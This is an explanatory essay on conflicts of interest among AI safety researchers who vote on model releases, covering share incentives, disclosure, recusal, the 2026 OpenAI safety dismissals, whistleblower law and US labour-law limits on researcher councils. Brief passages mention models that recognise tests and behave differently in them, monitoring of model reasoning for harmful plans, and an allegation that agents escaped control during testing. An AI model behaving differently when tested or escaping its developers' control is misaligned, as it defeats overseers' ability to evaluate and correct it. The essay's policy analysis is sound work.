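Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might affect its growth. According to EconoTimes, it also disclosed that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed training by more than a month. No one knows how much such a delay would move the share price. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, so a 5% drop would not be extraordinary.

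In a hypothetical case, a researcher owns $10 million of her employer's shares and has a vote on whether to delay a model's release by six weeks for more testing. She expects the delay to lower the share price by 5%. Releasing the model now carries some risk of an accident that would lower the price by 60%, and the testing would prevent that accident.

| Chance of an accident | Her expected loss from releasing now | Her loss from the delay | Choice that suits her financially |
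|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60,000 | $500,000 | Release |
| 3% | $180,000 | $500,000 | Release |
| 8.3% | $500,000 | $500,000 | Either |
| 15% | $900,000 | $500,000 | Delay |

So her shares can give her a financial reason for caution, but only when the risk is quite high. In the earlier example of a catastrophic release, the public is better off waiting at any risk above 1%. Between 1% and 8.3%, her financial interest conflicts with the public's. A worse accident wouldn't remove this conflict, because her shares can't fall below zero. Even if an accident would destroy the company, she would do better financially from a release at any risk under 5%.

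A smaller shareholding doesn't change these thresholds, but it weakens the temptation to release the model. At a 3% risk, releasing it is worth $320,000 to her and $3,200 to a colleague with $100,000 of shares. If the share price recovers once the model is out, she loses nothing unless she sells during the delay, so she has the most to lose when a vote falls just before she planned to sell.

Giving shares away does not necessarily solve the problem. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation programme. The company matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one, and those from newer staff one to one. If the researcher pledged half of her $10 million in shares and got the three-to-one match, a 5% fall in their value would cost her $250,000 and her chosen charities $1 million. If she thinks the charities will save lives, this may bias her more than the $500,000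 she originally stood to lose.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the listing price, those shares would be worth $112 billion, and the founders would keep about $4 billion each on average. Canelakes notes that the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder could give away 98% of her shares and still help direct the founders' controlling vote, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A company can therefore choose to separate power over its decisions from a financial stake in it.

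### Interests other than money

A researcher without shares could still want a particular outcome, such as the release of a model she helped build. A researcher who designed a safety test may also lean towards release, because arguing for more time would mean admitting that her test was weak. A colleague with an idea for a better test has a bias towards delay.

Researchers mostly earn credit and promotion for releasing models, since launches are visible and no one can identify an accident that a delay prevented. But safety researchers build their reputations partly by finding alarming behaviour, and it is hard to write an exciting paper about a model that shows none.

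Teams also compete for computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got it. A safety team that is repeatedly denied computing power might use a vote on releases to get it, and a team developing new capabilities might dismiss a real warning as another attempt to do so.

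Hopes of a future job can also make overseers more lenient or more strict. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that credit analysts who went to work for a company they had rated had inflated its ratings before they moved. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending companies against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to show off their skills. A safety researcher hoping for a product job might be too lenient about a launch, while one hoping to work for a regulator or a safety nonprofit might be too strict.

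The AI safety field is small, and its funders, nonprofits and companies overlap. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety among other causes and is now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with its executive director, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Ties like these could make a researcher more cautious, if her friends think AI is dangerous, or more trusting of a company her friends run.

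A researcher has a conflict of interest when she would lose funding or friends by changing her mind about whether AI is dangerous. The belief itself is not a conflict, and excluding everyone with a strong opinion on the subject would exclude most people who have thought about it.

Having a stake in a decision can bias even honest researchers. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same file on a motorcycle accident and had them negotiate a settlement from opposing sides. When people learned their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. People who know what they want to find seem to read the evidence differently. A company could reduce this bias by making researchers write down what would count as a pass before they see any results.

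### Disclosure can backfire

The easiest remedy is to have researchers declare their interests, but the best-known experiment on disclosure found that it made things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accuracy. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers were paid more for accurate estimates and others for high ones. Among the estimators whose advisers were paid more for high estimates, only one group knew about the incentive.

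| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the advisers to add another $4.00 to their suggestions, but the estimators took off only another $2.67, so they earned less. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, as the biased expert does in the economists' model. They may also have felt free to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned.

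Estimating the coins in a jar is very different from deciding whether to release a model, and later experiments had more mixed results. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that experience and reputation could weaken the harmful effect of disclosure. That is only partly reassuring for an AI company, where colleagues deal with each other for years but may never learn whether a delay was necessary. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, and those who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them. A disclosure rule might therefore do the most good before a researcher joins a committee, by giving her a reason to sell her shares.

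Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after she admitted a conflict but felt more pressure to follow her advice, partly because refusing would deny her the benefit. The pressure eased if someone else disclosed the conflict, or if people could decide in private or change their minds later. A safety committee could adopt all three measures fairly easily by having a company lawyer report members' holdings, voting by secret ballot and confirming the vote a few days later.

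### Recusal

Recusal means that someone with an interest in a decision takes no part in it. US federal employees generally can't work on a case involving a particular company if they own more than $15,000 of its publicly traded shares. An AI company that applied this limit to its own staff would disqualify almost everyone from voting. Recusal is more useful for interests that only some colleagues have, such as having led the training of the model in question or being married to the head of product.

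Votes by the US Food and Drug Administration's panels of outside experts on whether to recommend new drugs provide some evidence of how much such interests matter. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) studied the votes of nearly 1,400 panel members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker supported the drug 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members who also had ties to the maker's competitors showed no such bias. Companies may prefer to hire experts who already like their drugs, so money may not explain the whole gap.

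Lurie and colleagues (2006) found that removing members with conflicts of interest from FDA drug advisory committees would often have made the vote less favourable to a drug, but would not have changed which side won. Conflicts could have a greater effect at an AI company, where every voter might have the same one.

### Overseers without a stake

Another approach is to give the decision to people with no money in the company, as Anthropic does in part with its trustees. But the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's listing documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of share for employees that carries votes on a few matters but no right to profits. This formally separates votes from money, but the same employees own other shares worth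 billions.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, so it will have more to give away if the company does well. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The rule that these directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions should help, but they could still persuade themselves that a richer foundation serves the mission.

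Owners can also give up a stake voluntarily. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard cites a report that they moved their shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. A researcher could do the same before taking a governance role, though she might still care what happened to the nonprofit's money.

### Cash pay, fixed terms and cooling-off periods

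A company could pay in cash rather than shares the few researchers who have power over releases, and buy out the shares they already have. OpenAI's purchase of $7 billion of staff shares shows a large private company can afford this. The researchers would give up any future rise in the share price, so the company might have to pay them more than the shares' current value.

The researcher could also swap her shares for a fund that holds several competing AI companies. She would then have little reason to care which company launched first, but she would still lose money if an accident damaged the whole industry. Her position would resemble that of the drug panel members with ties to competing firms. The swap would not remove a general bias in favour of AI, and the fund could lose value if she supported strict regulation.

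Limiting researchers to one fixed term would reduce their incentive to please whoever controls reappointment. American rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years and stay off that audit for another five. A three-year term might suit an AI company better because knowledge of the models goes out of date quickly. If terms were much shorter, researchers would leave just as they had learned how the company makes decisions.

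A cooling-off period bars someone from taking certain jobs for a while after she leaves a post. A researcher who had to wait a year before joining a product team would be less tempted to go easy on that team's model. The same wait should apply to jobs at safety organizations that she has funded or evaluated on the company's behalf, since the prospect of those jobs could bias her too. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a company would probably have to keep her on its payroll during the wait. This would be expensive, but it would cost much less than a launch.

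### Would these rules exclude the people who know most?

Most people who understand the tests run on frontier models learned about them at a company that paid them in shares. They also tend to have strong opinions and friends in the field. If a company excluded everyone with an interest in the outcome, its committee could be neutral but lack the expertise to judge whether a test is good.

This is a good argument against trying to remove every interest, but it is weak against removing the largest, because a researcher who sells $10 million of shares still knows how the tests work. When an interest can't be removed, as with the person who trained the model, that person can explain the evidence and answer questions, then leave before the vote.

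A researcher's shares are also much less of a concern when she wants to stop a release. In the example, voting for the delay costs her $500,000 if the price falls as she expects, so colleagues have reason to take her seriously. Her vote to release deserves more suspicion because it protects her money. A company could therefore let researchers with shares delay a release but leave approval to people who have none. It would still need to watch for other motives for delay, such as a quarrel with the team that built the model. The arrangement also wouldn't stop a researcher who has doubts from keeping quiet to protect her shares, so the company would still have good reason to pay her in cash instead.

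## What happens to researchers who object, and what protects them?

A company that pays a researcher in cash can still dismiss her. American employers can generally dismiss someone at any time and for any reason, unless a contract or a particular law forbids that reason, and they often don't have to say what the reason was. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, the company and the researchers gave accounts that nobody outside the company has been able to reconcile.

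### The three dismissals at OpenAI

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping models monitorable, so that people can read a model's written reasoning and notice any harmful plans in it. Both helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang managed programmes on the safety team and co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the organizers of the July petition adopted.

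OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say the company gave each of them a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
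|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak said he was told the reason verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

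On 8 October the three published the letter they had sent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They argued that OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They wrote that Balesni, who had been negotiating an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable, had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They said Wang had clicked on one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

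They also denied a rumour that they had leaked information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, and said the article had damaged their own work. Some colleagues had apparently also heard that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but they said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

The letter contained requests that OpenAI carry out its promise to embed outside safety auditors, keep its models monitorable, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. The three former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

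OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

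Later that month, a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), described the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had investigated the break-in with METR.

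On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer. In their letter, they also said that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing needed to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. No public information connects those two employees with the three OpenAI dismissed.

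The fear about METR has not come true so far. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR would be one of four outside organizations working inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

### What the public evidence can't settle

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the dismissals were retaliation, because the company has not published the messages, the policies or the findings of its investigation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If that is right, a company could reasonably want to keep it secret. But it is unclear from the report who shared the information or whether anyone had approved sharing it.

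The known facts fit either account. Three different reasons for three people might mean that a broad investigation found three separate problems, or that OpenAI looked for something to use against each of them. Many people who work on security use disappearing messages out of habit, but these messages also stop an employer from checking what an employee shared, and may have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the three.

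It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things, and whether the investigation began before or after the three annoyed their managers. If OpenAI had only warned a product manager who accidentally opened an executive's email, for example, dismissing Wang for the same thing would look like a pretext. The Safety and Security Committee could presumably get both answers, but neither it nor the other two bodies seem to have replied publicly to the letter.

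The dismissals can discourage other researchers even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Someone who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong will probably avoid anything that might resemble it, including conversations with METR that the company wants her to have. Publishing the rules would make this less likely without revealing anything about the three cases.

### Earlier disputes

Timnit Gebru co-led a team on AI ethics at Google. In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. She had also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to colleagues. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research,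 said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached its reviewers one day before the deadline instead of two weeks before. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, but she did not return.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that this was normal at the time. He also said he had angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said raising those concerns did not lead to his dismissal. The Decoder reported that he was an ally of Sutskever, so office politics could have been a third motive.

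In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, and that she denies it.

In each case the employer blamed the person's conduct, while the person blamed the employer's reaction to a concern they had raised. Both can be partly right, because people who object strongly sometimes break rules, and managers may enforce rules against a critic that they wouldn't enforce against anyone else.

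OpenAI could also put pressure on people after they left. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After the news site *Vox* revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the threat. But departing employees could not have counted on keeping their shares, so the threat could keep them quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

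### How common is retaliation?

Researchers have studied whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger at work) for decades, mostly in other industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

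That figure says little about the risk to someone who tells her boss about a weak test. Suppose that 1,000 employees raise concerns internally and their employers punish 100 of them. Of those 100, 40 go public, because the company ignored them and they have little left to lose. Only 10 of the other 900 go public, since most got an answer they could live with. A study of the 50 public cases would find retaliation in 80% of them, eight times the true rate of 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

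Other biases push the figure down. People who expect severe retaliation may never speak, and some who suffer it sign a settlement that bars them from talking about it. And Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that someone eventually exposed.

Surveys avoid some of these problems, but their results vary widely. In a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of US federal employees who thought their agency had identified them as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. In 2020, 79% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit. Employers are unlikely to have become that much worse in three years, so the answers must depend heavily on the questions and on who responds.

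There is no comparable survey of AI researchers. The famous dismissals are a selected sample, like the fraud cases, and many researchers have objected without any known punishment. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition, and nobody has reported that the company dismissed anyone for signing. But signing a petition with hundreds of others is much safer than objecting alone to a particular release.

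Suing is also unreliable. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, found that employees won only 3.6% of the cases Labor Department investigators decided in the first three years. Investigators rejected many claims on narrow legal grounds, such as who counted as an employee, without deciding whether retaliation had occurred.

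### What California protects

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, as Fortune (2025) describes. It also has a section on whistleblowers, which covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for a disclosure, or use a contract to prevent one, if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

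- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, which in SB 53 means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- the company has broken SB 53 itself.

A covered employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update whoever made the report every month and show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a report accuses. An employee who reports anonymously may still be identifiable if only four people ran the test she describes.

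The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, told his followers that he knew of no law protecting disclosures like those OpenAI alleged, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on the dismissals. This lack of protection is a particular problem for Korbak, because SB 53 would not protect what he told METR even if OpenAI had asked him to talk to it. To be protected, he would have to show that OpenAI really dismissed him for something he had said inside the company or to the government.

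California's attorney general now has more reason to welcome such reports from researchers. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the state's inquiry.

### Would SB 53 protect a vote?

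Suppose the researcher who wants six more weeks of testing sits on a release committee. She votes against the release, loses, and two months later the company dismisses her. A court applying SB 53 would have to ask:

1. Was she a covered employee? She tests models for danger, so probably yes. A colleague on the committee who only trains models might not be.
2. Did she disclose information? A bare "no" reveals almost nothing. Her evidence that the model can recognise tests is information, and it might count even if the committee had already seen it. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled, under the state's general whistleblower law, that telling an employer something it already knows can be a protected disclosure.
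3. Did she tell the right person? Her manager or the chief executive would qualify. Other committee members might not.
4. Did she have reasonable cause to believe there was a serious danger or a violation? Doubt about a test is not obviously a "specific and substantial" danger. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If the framework tells staff to compensate for models that behave differently in tests, and the company didn't, she could be reporting a violation.
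5. Did the disclosure contribute to her dismissal? She only has to show that this is more likely than not. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

The last rule helps her a great deal, but she can use it only if the first four questions are answered in her favour. Her position would be fairly strong if she had sent her manager a memo before the vote explaining the danger and the relevant part of the framework, but weak if she had only voted no. The company could then even admit that it dismissed her for voting badly, and argue that a vote is an exercise of judgement and not a disclosure.

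SB 53 would probably help her even less if the company removed her from the committee but kept her employed, because she would have to convince a court that the removal was retaliation. The law doesn't prevent a company from abolishing the committee.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had no whistleblower section when the governor signed it in December 2025. Researchers there have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is in some ways broader than SB 53. It covers all employees, former employees and individual contractors. They can report a danger to public health or safety if it is substantial and specific, with no minimum number of deaths. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity, which is closer to voting against a release than reporting a danger is. Employees normally have to try to notify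 the employer before going to a public body, and the law doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, among others. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months, but a researcher can also go straight to the authorities. She can go public if they fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report.

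These rules suit a dispute about testing better than California's do. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, so a researcher who reports that a test was too weak could be reporting a breach. But a researcher in San Francisco who lost her job could not count on a European court to restore it. The directive will mainly help staff at the companies' European offices, and it doesn't apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

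The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would cover reports to regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or their own managers. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

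Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that even that bill could leave out evaluators whom a company has contracted to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap would exclude some reports about SB 53. A June 2026 draft of a much broader House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), also included a section against retaliation.

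### Protecting a post instead of a report

These laws all protect people for reporting something, but a law can also protect whoever holds a particular post. European law, for example, bars employers from dismissing data protection officers for doing their job. German law goes further, and many companies there can dismiss the officer only for a reason serious enough to justify firing someone without notice. German works council members have similar protection.

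| | Protection for a report | Protection for a post (German data protection officer) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Anyone who makes a qualifying report | One named person |
| When it starts | After she reports | When she takes the post |
| What the dispute is about | What she reported and why the employer acted | Whether the employer had a serious enough reason |
| If the employer reorganises the job away | She must show that her report was a cause | Normally not a good enough reason |
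| If she has poor judgement | The employer can dismiss her for it | The employer may have to keep her |

Protecting the post greatly helps a researcher with a vote, because she doesn't have to fit each objection into a legal category. She could vote against a release because the tests were too thin, without claiming that the model might kill 50 people. But the company may deny the post staff and information, and she can find a poor performance review as hard to challenge as the engineers at Boeing did. Most researchers would not hold such a post, so they would still need protection when they report concerns.

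In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its data protection officer within months of the appointment because it wanted to outsource the work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could forbid this, even though the reason had nothing to do with how the officer did the job. But it said national protection must not prevent an employer from removing an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the work properly.

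In a second case, a man was both data protection officer and chair of the works council at X-FAB, a German chipmaker. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the court held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data, because he would be checking his own decisions. Germany's highest labour court later ruled that the two posts were incompatible, since a works council chair helps decide which employee data the council asks for and how it uses that data. The company could therefore remove him as data protection officer.

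The same test would rule out a protected safety post for someone who had led the model's training, and perhaps for someone who had designed its safety tests. It also raises doubt about whether the holder should vote on releases. A data protection officer advises and monitors, while the company makes the decisions and takes responsibility for them. A researcher who votes to approve a release shares in that decision, and could later have to investigate whether it was a mistake. A power only to stop releases would create less of a conflict, because she would never have approved one.

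## Could a US AI company lawfully create a researchers' council or board seat?

An American company needs no one's permission to give one researcher the power to stop releases. It risks breaking the law if it sets up a body that speaks for employees, because the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects unions, also forbids employers to run substitutes for them. A board seat raises fewer legal problems, though only shareholders can elect a researcher to it.

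### The ban on company unions

In the early 1930s many US companies set up employee committees to keep independent unions out. A manager at the Greyhound bus company wrote that the company should pick committee members who "will not be radical". Congress responded to such committees with the National Labor Relations Act, which makes it illegal for an employer to dominate a labour organization, interfere in its formation or running, or support it financially. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act.

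The leading modern case is the NLRB's *Electromation, Inc.* (1992). Electromation, a parts maker with about 200 employees, changed its attendance bonus after heavy losses, and 68 employees signed a petition against the change. The company then created "action committees" of employees and managers on subjects such as absence and pay. It set the committees' size and goals, and paid members for their time. One committee proposed a new bonus scheme, and when the company's controller called it too expensive, the employees proposed a cheaper one. The NLRB ruled the committees illegal, and the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the ruling in 1994.

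The NLRB's test goes like this:

1. Do employees take part in the group?
2. Does it exist, at least partly, for "dealing with" the employer?
3. Do those dealings concern grievances, labour disputes, pay, hours or conditions of work?
4. If so, did the employer dominate the group, interfere in it or support it?

The US Supreme Court held in 1959 that "dealing with" is broader than bargaining. It means that the group makes proposals and managers consider them, usually as a regular practice. A suggestion box or a brainstorming session doesn't count. An employer dominates a group if it created the group, decided what it would do and could end it at will. It is not a defence that the employer meant well or that staff like the group.

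The usual remedy is an order to disband the group, with no fine. But a single unhappy employee can start a case, so a company could lose a council that nearly everyone liked.

### What a safety council could discuss

Suppose an AI company creates a council of nine researchers, elected by their colleagues, to advise the chief executive on releases. Employees take part, and management accepts or rejects their proposals, so the first two conditions are met. The council probably does not meet the third, because whether a test is sound, or whether a model needs six more weeks of testing, is not a question about pay, hours or conditions of work. Some doubt remains because in *Electromation* the NLRB left open how the law treats committees that deal only with quality or efficiency.

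Workplace safety is different because it is a condition of work. In *EFCO Corporation v. NLRB* (2000), a manufacturer had chosen the first members of an employee safety committee, which sent its proposals to a committee of managers. The NLRB found this illegal, and the Fourth Circuit upheld its order.

An AI company would find it hard to separate technical questions from working conditions. Six more weeks of testing means more work for somebody, and a council that proposes extra staff to end night shifts is discussing hours. If it asks the company to rehire a dismissed safety researcher, it is raising a grievance. A single remark about working conditions is unlikely to matter, but a mostly technical agenda won't protect a council that regularly makes proposals about them.

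After the dismissals at OpenAI, researchers might well want a council to discuss dismissals. A company takes less legal risk by giving such a panel the final say over retaliation complaints than by asking for its advice. A panel that decides employees' complaints itself, without negotiating with management, is not "dealing with" the employer. But in Keeler Brass, a 1995 case, a grievance committee recommended rehiring someone and then went back and forth with the company about it, and the NLRB counted that as dealing.

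The same logic applies to a researchers' council that could put a release on hold, which would look much like the production teams at a can factory in Texas. Those teams could stop the line without a manager's approval, and could call a customer to turn back a delivery of scratched cans. In *Crown Cork & Seal Co* (2001), the NLRB ruled that the teams were lawful because they were doing management's job. Three higher committees only made recommendations on many subjects, including pay rises and suspensions, but the plant manager had rarely if ever overruled them, so the Board treated them as management too.

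| Design of the council | Likely position under US labour law |
|---|---|
| Company creates it to advise on tests and releases only | Probably lawful |
| It also makes proposals on workload or dismissals | Probably illegal |
| It can hold releases on its own authority | Probably lawful, but members may lose union rights |
| Researchers create and run it themselves | Lawful, if the company doesn't take it over or fund it |

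### When power costs employees their union rights

The warning in the third row comes from *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980). Professors at Yeshiva, a private university in New York, wanted to bargain through a union. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they were managers, whom the Act does not protect, because they decided what to teach, how to grade and, in effect, which students to admit. The administration could overrule them but rarely did. The court compared this to choosing a company's product, its terms of sale and its customers. Researchers with a consent right over releases would help decide much the same things.

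Most AI researchers would keep their rights. The court said that professionals do not become managers merely by using their judgement on projects assigned to them, so a researcher does not become a manager by designing a test and reporting that a model failed. How many researchers risk losing their rights depends on how many share the governing power. If 1,000 researchers elect a council of nine, the nine are most at risk. If all 1,000 vote on each release, as a university faculty votes on courses, the company could argue that they are all managers.

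Many senior researchers already lack these rights because the Act also excludes supervisors. Supervisors use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such actions. A team leader would often qualify. Directing fifty AI agents would not make a researcher a supervisor, since the agents are not employees.

A company can refuse to bargain with managers and can dismiss them for organizing. Managers also lose the Act's protection for employees who protest together about working conditions. Losing that protection may matter little to a safety researcher, because it is weak when the protest is about danger to others. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the NLRB held that the Act did not protect nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had called for the patients' sake.

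These rules have been fairly stable. In 1996, Congress passed a bill to relax the ban, but President Clinton vetoed it. A Republican bill in 2022 would have let committees at the largest companies elect a non-voting board member, but it did not pass. For nearly all of 2025, the NLRB could not decide cases because President Trump had dismissed a member, leaving it without the three it needs. The Senate confirmed two new members that December, but the Board does not appear to have changed its approach to employee committees since.

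### How an employee could join the board

Delaware lets employees sit on boards, and chief executives usually do. But shareholders elect the directors, so a staff vote has no legal force by itself. A company could get around this in three ways:

- The board could promise to nominate whomever the staff choose. Shareholders could still vote against her.
- The company's charter could create a class of shares with the right to elect one director, and give those shares to employees or to a body that represents them.
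- Someone who already controls a seat could give it to the staff's candidate. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial business, and Anthropic's trust appoints four of its seven.

United Airlines, a listed Delaware company, has used special shares since 1994. The pilots' union and the machinists' union each hold a single share that elects one director. Anthropic's special class of employee shares already carries some votes, so letting it elect a director would not be a large change.

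A company could also give researchers a consent right without a board seat. Delaware allows a charter to assign some of the board's powers to other people. Since 2024 it has also let companies sign contracts with shareholders under which certain decisions need the approval of a named person or body. Shareholders or the other party to the contract could still agree to end such a right, but management could not drop it on its own, as it could an internal policy.

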